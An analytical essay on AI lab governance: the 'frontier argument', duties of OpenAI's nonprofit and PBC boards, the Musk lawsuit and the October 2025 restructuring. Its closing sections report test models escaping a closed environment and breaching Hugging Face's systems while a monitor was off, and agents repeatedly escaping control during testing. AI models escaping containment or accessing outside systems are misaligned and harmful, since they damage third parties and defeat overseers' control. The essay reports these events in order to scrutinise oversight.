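A board that relies on the lab's influence over rivals should try to measure that influence. It could list the lab's safety practices, record when each rival adopted them, and compare adoption when the lab was ahead with adoption when it was behind. Amodei gives an anecdote, that rivals take an interest in a practice once job candidates mention it, without making this comparison.

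Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models lost ground to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. That September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei says a White House agreement with AI companies has since called for similar steps across the industry. If Anthropic's example contributed to that agreement, the company had influence without a clear lead. But this is only one case, and the White House may have had other reasons.

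A sincere board should also be able to say what would change its mind. For this release, it might decide in advance to wait if the misuse estimate exceeded 3%, or if the rival agreed to wait too. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is less useful, because it doesn't specify what evidence would lead to that belief. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI has a clearer condition, but Not For Private Gain still asks what OpenAI has done to prepare to carry it out.

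The best evidence is a decision in which a lab chose safety to its own disadvantage. For example, Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, a delay Amodei put at roughly six months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. In November 2026, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter there, Roger Dearnaley, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

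Such decisions are harder to fake than a mission statement, and they show that the frontier argument does not always lead Anthropic to move as fast as it can. But they leave open whether the argument was sound when the company went ahead, so an investigator would want to see those decisions too.

### Would any court look this closely?

If a PBC balances competing interests, a stockholder's challenge to its release decision would probably fail, because the decision would get the same safe harbor that ended the MPower case. Glover and Korn caution against reading too much into that case, and a better-prepared stockholder might obtain the minutes. But if the minutes showed that informed directors had chosen the $3 billion over the lower risk, the stockholder would probably still lose.

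Under the other two duties, an attorney general can ask questions without going to court. California's memorandum requires senior members of OpenAI's PBC to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. It also requires the PBC to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. An official at one of these meetings could ask why the directors released a model at 2% when they could have had 1%, without first alleging gross negligence. If the answer led to a dispute over the memorandum, a San Francisco court would hear that dispute.

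According to Not For Private Gain, nothing about the meetings is public, so it is hard to tell whether officials ask such questions. Facts can still come out in other ways, such as court testimony. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

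A duty can also affect a decision before anyone investigates that decision. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards to take annual training on their duties to the mission. A director who has learned that the $3 billion does not count as a return must find another reason to release or vote to wait. A director determined to release can always use the frontier argument. But an undecided director may notice that nobody at the meeting has explained how three extra months of sales would make anyone safer.

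## OpenAI under charitable control, 2015 to 2025

From December 2015 to October 2025, a charity's board controlled OpenAI's work and had to connect sales to the charity's purpose. OpenAI used the case for staying at the frontier to do this, first to justify taking investors' money and later to justify a plan to end the charity's control.

### What the founders wrote down

Parts of the case for staying at the frontier are older than OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff roughly as a startup would. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin et al., 2025) quotes the email.

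The certificate OpenAI filed in Delaware that December gave its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to make it open source (free for anyone to inspect and reuse) "when applicable." The text appears in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked California's attorney general to sue OpenAI. By April 2020, an amended certificate had replaced this wording with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

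Under the 2015 wording, paying for AI development was itself the charity's purpose, so the directors barely needed the frontier argument to justify building AI. They would have had to explain secrecy or private profit. The amendment made the purpose an outcome, with building AI only one way to achieve it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, made the same distinction in 2019 when he said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

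The California petitioners argue that OpenAI could not lawfully drop the open-source commitment for anything it had built with earlier donations. They admit that open-source AI raises real concerns, but they think OpenAI's motive was profit, and the timing gives them some support. In July 2019, months before OpenAI filed the amended certificate, it gave Microsoft an exclusive license to sell one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), by the federal judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes the license. But the words "when applicable" had always left the directors some room to keep a model closed.

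### The capped-profit company

By 2017, the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Musk, a co-founder and one of the largest donors, proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow." The others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. That September, Musk threatened to stop giving unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance.

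Brockman's private notes from that autumn, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit, are less reassuring. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie." The notes are good evidence that at least one of the people behind the change was thinking about his own fortune, but not that OpenAI could have managed without investors, since Brockman could have been right about the price of computing power whatever his motives.

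Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The charity controlled the subsidiary through a company that it wholly owned. Under the subsidiary's operating agreement, the mission and OpenAI's Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" (quoted in the May 2025 update to *Not For Private Gain*, by Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and colleagues). Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this priority even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the charity's directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

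This was OpenAI's best use of the frontier argument, because it needed the money and offered investors a share of the returns without changing the organization's purpose. The charity could continue the same work through a company it controlled, which is close to what the Delaware Supreme Court looked for in the Kirby Foundation's stock swap. Even the California petitioners called the structure "technically acceptable."

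The financial terms are harder to defend. "Substantially all" of the charity's intellectual property and all of its employees moved to the subsidiary. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the charity received a capped stake in the subsidiary in return, and that this was fair value based on an independent valuation. The charity was also entitled to any profit left after investors reached their caps. But an OpenAI representative testified that the overall cap was "north of $250 billion," so the charity might have waited a very long time for that profit.

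Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, with returns capped at $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion respectively. The $60 billion cap was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, it would double about every four years and so do little to limit Microsoft's returns.

By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman was considering ending the charity's control. According to Gonzalez Rogers, he shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk." The risk was presumably that tax officials would decide the charity was operating for private gain. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by reducing the private gain, but it planned to remove the charity's control instead.

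### A board that could fire but not prevail

In November 2023, the charity's board removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as a director. The petitioners say the board acted because Altman had been dishonest about safety processes, failed to disclose important financial information and behaved badly toward staff. By the end of the month, Altman was chief executive again, and directors who had voted against him had resigned.

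The petitioners blame people with a financial interest in OpenAI for overturning the decision. OpenAI's lawyers credit "virtually all" of its employees, say there is no evidence that they acted for money, and point out that the board soon added five independent directors. Employees with valuable stakes could have been protecting their money, their work or both, and those motives seem hard to separate now.

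OpenAI's board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it could not run a leading lab without the staff and investors who wanted Altman back. The frontier argument made this problem worse. If the mission requires OpenAI to be at the frontier, losing the people and money that keep it there damages the mission, so the mission itself gives directors a reason to give in. Directors who thought the mission could survive without a leading OpenAI would have been in a stronger position. A charity's board that accepts the frontier argument therefore gives anyone who can threaten the lab's position some power over its decisions, even if the operating agreement clearly puts the mission first.

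### The plan to give up control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The charity would exchange its financial interest for shares in the PBC and hire staff to pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission."

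Hedley and colleagues noticed that this complaint is flawed because a charity's board may already consider investors' interests when doing so helps the mission. The board is barred only from favoring them at the mission's expense. The plan would have removed that limit, allowing the board to pursue investors' returns for their own sake.

Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter sent to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. They argued mainly that control over how AGI is built was so important to OpenAI's purpose that the directors could not give it up at any price. They compared the plan to give up that control to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

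OpenAI promised that the plan would create one of the best-funded charities in history. Hedley and colleagues replied that most of this wealth was not new, because the charity would be swapping one financial interest in the business for another. The announced plan did not put a price on the control the charity would lose.

The signers also answered the argument that OpenAI needed ordinary shares to compete with its rivals. They accepted that this might be relevant, but said it would help the mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI ahead of those rivals. They argued that OpenAI differed from its rivals mainly in having a charity's duty to put humanity first, which the plan would remove. They did not think OpenAI's record made up for losing that duty. According to the letter, the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its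 computing power to the team working on AGI safety. If the fear was that China would build AGI first, they said, OpenAI could offer its staff and computing power to another American lab.

This seriously weakens the fifth premise of the frontier argument, that the lab is more careful than whoever would take its place. OpenAI could not reasonably cite its charitable duty as the reason it should lead and then drop that duty to stay in the lead. It would have needed another reason to think itself more careful than Google or Anthropic.

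The claim that control was part of the purpose is weaker, because the mission does not mention control. The word "ensure" suggests more than hoping AGI goes well and making grants, but a charity could conceivably help ensure a good outcome by funding research or advising governments. Control is better described as a means, though perhaps one that money could not replace.

The letter's argument still holds after this correction. In the New York hospital case, the judge allowed directors to abandon their charity's central work only as a last resort, and he objected to spending the proceeds on a different purpose. OpenAI's December plan looks uncomfortably similar, because the charity would have stopped directing the development of AI and taken up health care and education, which are good causes but not obviously ways to make AGI go well. Serving the public was not enough in *Holt*, the California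 case about the osteopathic college, so OpenAI would also have had to tie the new projects to its own mission.

A fair objection to the letter is that the board's control is worth less than the signers suggest, because the board tried to use it in November 2023 and failed. The signers partly conceded this by asking the attorneys general for a board with its own staff and budget, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the business, as well as an end to the plan.

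### OpenAI changes course

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, its lawyers wrote to California's attorney general to defend this much milder plan. They were responding to the petition, not to the *Not for Private Gain* letter.

OpenAI repeated that it needed capital to keep up with its rivals, and warned that AGI might otherwise be controlled by a few powerful people. Its lawyers applied the same reasoning to employees' shares, which enriched private people but which OpenAI said it needed to hire the engineers who could build safe AGI. OpenAI compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that pursues its mission partly through a for-profit company it controls, the maker of the Firefox browser.

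This is a sound argument for raising money and simplifying the shares. It treats revenue and investors' returns as means, and control by the charity makes someone responsible for checking whether those means still work. But the argument does not justify the plan OpenAI had just dropped, because the company evidently had an alternative to giving up charitable control. In December it had presented a structure without that control as the way to fund the mission. Less than five months later, it had found a structure that kept the charity in control, and it completed that restructuring in October.

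The new plan did give investors something they wanted by removing the caps on their profits. Altman said in his announcement that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. That is a reasonable point about how much wealth any one company is likely to capture. But the charity was supposed to receive everything above the caps, and Hedley, Whitmer and colleagues warned that removing them could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to investors.

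The lawyers and the critics also disagreed about what the charity's assets were. OpenAI said they were mainly its stakes in the subsidiary, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. If the charity has no other assets, the directors' main task in a restructuring is to get a fair price. That is not enough if the power to direct a leading AI lab is also an asset. The judge in the New York hospital case made a similar point when he criticized a sale price that included the value of the buildings but not that of the working hospital. The critics have the stronger argument, because OpenAI's mission is about how AGI turns out, and shares alone give a charity little influence over that.

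The May update called the reversal encouraging but asked what "control" would mean. Under the old operating agreement, the charity had managed the subsidiary directly and the mission came first. Under ordinary PBC law, the charity would only choose the directors, who would have the balancing duty. The charity could fire them for favoring profit, but their replacements would have the same duty. The attorneys general supervised the charity's board, so their influence over the business would shrink along with the charity's.

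Hedley, Whitmer and colleagues suggested that the balancing duty might sometimes require directors to choose profit. The MPower decision of July 2026 makes that look unlikely, but directors would still be free to choose profit. The update asked OpenAI to remove that freedom by writing a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's charter. OpenAI's final terms with the California Attorney General, settled in October 2025, imposed that duty only for safety and security issues.

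### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and added Microsoft that November. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. Three claims reached a jury:

- OpenAI's charity, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations.
- They and the for-profit company had unjustly enriched themselves, meaning that they had kept gains they ought in fairness to give back.
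- Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach of trust.

Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reports that the judge told jurors a gift creates a charitable trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose. Money for research on a particular disease would qualify, but a general gift to a hospital would not. Musk said he gave his money for safe, open-source AI that would benefit humanity and enrich nobody. OpenAI said the money was general support.

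In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up," as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss the claim before trial, which meant only that Musk had enough evidence for a jury to consider it.

The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. OpenAI's lawyers used the frontier argument, telling the jury that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They also argued that nobody had stolen the charity, since the Foundation's stake had made it worth about $200 billion.

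Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. He said the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants instead of doing AI research, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The complaint has some merit, because a charity does not fulfill its purpose by getting rich. But the mission does not require the Foundation to do the research itself. The Foundation could also serve the mission by making grants that help AGI go well or by exercising real supervision over the company.

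The jury decided none of this because its nine members found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, counting from when he knew, or should have known, that he had a claim. Since he filed on 5 August 2024, the cutoff dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. Musk said he recognized the breach only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before the 2021 cutoff, according to *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026).

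Those findings ended the case. The jurors answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form and skipped the rest, including whether anyone had breached a trust and whether Microsoft had helped. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) wrongly says the jury found no breach, although it then gives the actual ground for the verdict.

The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court appears not to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026.

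William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision "a substantive one." In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he also treats it as confirming that OpenAI is a mission-driven nonprofit. The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue and did not decide whether he was right, so the verdict does not support that reading. Musk's supporters also cannot read it as a finding that OpenAI broke its promises before 2021. The defendants had argued both that Musk knew enough to sue by then and that he had nothing to sue over.

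No court has decided whether the frontier argument satisfies a charity director's duty of obedience. Even if Musk had won, the verdict might not have settled the question, because the jury would have been enforcing the terms of his gifts, while the duty of obedience concerns the purpose stated in the charity's own certificate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have asked a judge to decide it, but they negotiated conditions with OpenAI instead.

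## OpenAI since October 2025: a charity's board, a PBC's board and a mission-only rule for safety

The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated largely the same conditions with OpenAI and set them out in two documents. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection the next day, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised that under the concessions "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

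The agreements left a charity in control of the business but did not put the whole business under a charity's duty. The duty that applies depends on which board is deciding and what the decision is about.

### Which duty governs which decision

The directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity, must further OpenAI's mission in every decision. According to the memorandum, they owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the Foundation's public beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice takes to be "all of humanity."

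The PBC's directors ordinarily have the balancing duty. When they set the price of ChatGPT or sign a contract for computing power, they may treat investors' returns as a goal. On safety and security issues, the mission-only rule in the PBC's charter lets them consider only the mission, so investors' returns or a business partner's deadline can count only if they affect whether AGI benefits humanity.

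| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, hiring and ordinary contracts | PBC board | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | PBC board, subject to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Only the mission |
| Whether to require more safeguards or halt a release | SSC | Only the mission |
| Who sits on the PBC's board | Foundation board | The mission |
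| Selling the company or changing its stated mission | PBC board, with the Foundation's written approval | The PBC's directors balance; the Foundation's directors must further the mission |
| Lobbying on AI laws | PBC board | Stockholders' returns, the people affected and the mission, unless lobbying counts as a safety issue |

On the last row, Not For Private Gain regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. A safety law might prevent more harm than holding back any single model, but the PBC's directors could probably weigh investors' returns when deciding whether to oppose such a law.

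A stockholder who lost money through a delay could also challenge the mission-only rule, arguing that a charter cannot remove one of the three interests that section 365(a) tells directors to balance. The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter limit a board's usual powers, but no court appears to have decided whether that section is enough to support the rule. The stockholder's case would be weak in practice, because an informed board without a conflict could claim the safe harbor, and a board that balanced all three interests could have chosen the same delay.

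### The Foundation's special shares

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, the Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, or create most kinds of new stock that carry a vote on directors.

According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the PBC's charter, stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though holders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% at closing, so if every share has one vote, about 90% of the other shares would have had to back a removal for it to pass without the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so this is a fairly weak threat to a director who puts the mission first. The threat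 grows as the company issues shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

The Foundation could lose control more easily by giving it up. Its board decides whether to keep the Class N stock. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material reduction in the shares' rights, but the Foundation does not need California's permission. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching their duty to the charity.

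This could soon matter in practice. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after the offering. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, has asked Bonta to revisit the whole agreement, according to an Economic Security Project press release.

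OpenAI had said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern," and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The charity could therefore have reached AGI and declined to sell it. Not For Private Gain reports that the restructuring ended this protection, leaving the Foundation with its power over directors and its approval rights on safety. This somewhat weakens the argument for staying at the frontier, because reaching AGI first does more for the mission if a charity then decides what to do with it.

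### A committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's strongest direct power over the business belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum provides for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

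The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has been chair since before the restructuring. He may observe the PBC's board and committee meetings, and he receives the same information as its directors.

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control is real. He said the committee had formally requested two delays and that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions. When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had called that control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. CalMatters, a California news organization, reported similar doubts from other critics.

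Kolter's testimony only partly answers Weissman, because the published extracts do not give dates for the delays. The committee has had its present authority since September 2024, so one or both delays may predate the mission-only rule.

The committee also consists of part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In its September 2026 compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help with this work. The memorandum requires the PBC to lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge, so the Foundation can ask for engineers if the committee has none. If the Foundation and the PBC disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

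It may not have seen the need. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, and his answer was a fair description of who does the research. But he left out that the agreements deliberately kept the final say on safety with the nonprofit.

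### What counts as a safety issue

OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". Part of the answer is in the memorandum, which applies the mission-only rule to everything the SSC does as a committee, so the committee might be able to extend the rule by taking up more subjects. But the contract containing its approval right and a 2024 board resolution setting out its authority are both unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell where that right ends.

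Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon is plainly a safety issue, but decisions made months earlier are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain cites a press report that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of autumn 2026, uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the company treated using the technique as an engineering choice, the directors could count the savings as profit, but if they treated it as a safety issue, the savings would matter only as far as they served the mission. The group also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

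A reasonable definition would cover any decision that could noticeably change the chance of serious harm from OpenAI's systems. It would include the budget for monitoring but usually not the price of a subscription. OpenAI might resist this definition because it would cover so much of what a frontier lab does, including deciding how fast to train the next model.

Critics also complain that OpenAI has removed safety from the mission itself. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, treats this as a change to the nonprofit's mission. That goes too far, because the tax form is better evidence of how OpenAI chooses to describe itself than of its legal mission. The legally important wording is in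 the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum left as it was, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since.

### How the frontier argument survives the rule

The mission-only rule bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but they may still consider competitors. The rule allows a director to argue that a delay would let a less careful company take the lead and leave humanity worse off, because that is a claim about the mission.

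The restructuring agreements even give some support to the case for staying at the frontier. They require the PBC to use the principles in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to carry out its mission, and one of those principles, according to a summary of the Charter, is technical leadership. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, so directors can cite the document to argue for either speeding up or stopping.

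According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." But the group points out that the promise to stop competing is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and concludes that the promise does not currently bind the company legally. An attorney general could still ask why OpenAI was ignoring principles it had agreed to use.

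The rule does narrow the argument. Suppose a director opposes a delay and gives one of these reasons:

- **The share price will fall.** The rule plainly excludes this.
- **The share price will fall, so the Foundation will have less money to give away.** The rule seems to exclude this too, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder and the memorandum makes no exception for it.
- **Investors will withdraw, OpenAI will fall behind, and AGI will turn out worse for humanity.** The rule probably allows this, because the investors' reaction matters only through its effect on the mission.

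The second reason is the Foundation's financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. It also holds a warrant, which OpenAI says will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The whole company was worth about $500 billion at closing, so the target implies a value of roughly $5 trillion, and more if the company issues new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the SSC's decisions on releases. Committee members are supposed to ignore the warrant, but that may be difficult when their own charity stands to gain so much.

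The third reason resembles OpenAI's 2025 statement to California that it needed capital to keep up with richer and less careful companies. A director can therefore bring investors back into a safety decision by adding one more step to the argument. The rule still helps, because that step is a factual claim, and somebody can question whether investors would leave over a three-month delay and whether AGI would be more dangerous if OpenAI were not in the lead.

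OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI committed to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

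This reasoning differs from the frontier argument. OpenAI would be lowering its safeguards because its own caution prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere, rather than in order to lead. The mission-only rule allows this reason. But a rival's release also creates commercial pressure at the same time, and a board could easily mistake one reason for the other. If several labs had such a clause, each could also cite the others' looser standards to justify loosening its own. OpenAI's commitment to stay stricter than its rival limits how far its standards could fall this way, and the SSC could refuse to lower them.

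### Nine people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this is meant "to avoid fragmented governance," and the events of November 2023 lend that reasoning some support, since a nonprofit board that is cut off from the business may be unable to enforce its decisions. But directors can be well informed without a vote on the PBC's board, since Kolter receives its papers as an observer.

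The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI originally planned for an existing director to give up their PBC seat. Instead, it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, and on 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board, but the number on both boards has risen from seven to nine.

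*OpenAI Report Card* says Christiano's appointment met the requirement "just barely" and looked like public relations after the July security breach. The timing lends some support to that reading, but the choice was better than the verdict implies. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with expertise in overseeing safety, and Christiano has spent his career on the subject, though he has only one vote in 11.

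When the other nine directors' duties conflict, Delaware law doesn't let them meet each duty only in part. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who sit on the boards of both a parent corporation and its subsidiary owe their full duty to each.

On safety issues, the two duties mostly require the same thing, because both require the directors to serve the mission. They conflict on commercial decisions. Suppose the PBC's board approves a plan that will make investors a great deal of money and do nothing for humanity. The balancing duty may allow it. But the same people, meeting as the Foundation's board, must then ask whether they should keep their seats on the PBC's board after approving such a plan, and their charitable duty does not let them count investors' gains as an end.

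The cleanest solution would be for the nine to step aside and leave the question to Kolter and Christiano. MPower's board did something similar when it gave the decision on its disputed financing to a committee of directors with no stake in the deal. Neither restructuring agreement requires the nine to step aside. They do require annual training on directors' duties, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The compliance officer is an odd choice because the training has to cover when the Foundation's directors should overrule the PBC.

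Not For Private Gain says that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them becomes "effectively meaningless." It has also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

Some directors also have outside business interests. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

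Customers generally want better models sooner, and so do suppliers whose sales depend on OpenAI's growth. Directors with those interests may sincerely find the case for staying at the frontier more convincing than they otherwise would. None of this proves that a director has voted out of self-interest.

### The July 2026 breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

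Some of the decisions before the breach are now public. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff on 27 June linked suspicious activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." The company resumed the tests on 7 July, three days after the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on the tests.

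Much less is known about the SSC's part. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs or whether it had any role in the decisions to continue.

Not For Private Gain rates the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The rating is understandable, but a breach would be hard to prove. The rule restricts what directors may consider, and the public record does not show that any director considered these tests. If employees made the decisions on their own, the rule did not apply, and the better complaint would be that the directors failed to make sure such decisions reached them.

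The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped with this breach because OpenAI was testing the models internally. The committee also has authority over safety practices during development and can require safeguards at that stage. But while releases are scheduled and announced, the committee's part-time directors will hear about a risky internal test only if somebody tells them.

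California sued the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents (models acting on their own) more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

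OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to outside systems, according to Not For Private Gain, though it considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

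California brought its claims under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Under the mission-only rule, directors accused of rushing could answer with the frontier argument that speed served humanity. Good intentions are a much weaker defense in a nuisance case, where the main questions are whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public and whether it must stop.

### The August slowdown and the restart

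OpenAI did slow down after the breach, announcing on 7 August that it was delaying work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

OpenAI went further on 18 August. It had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework.

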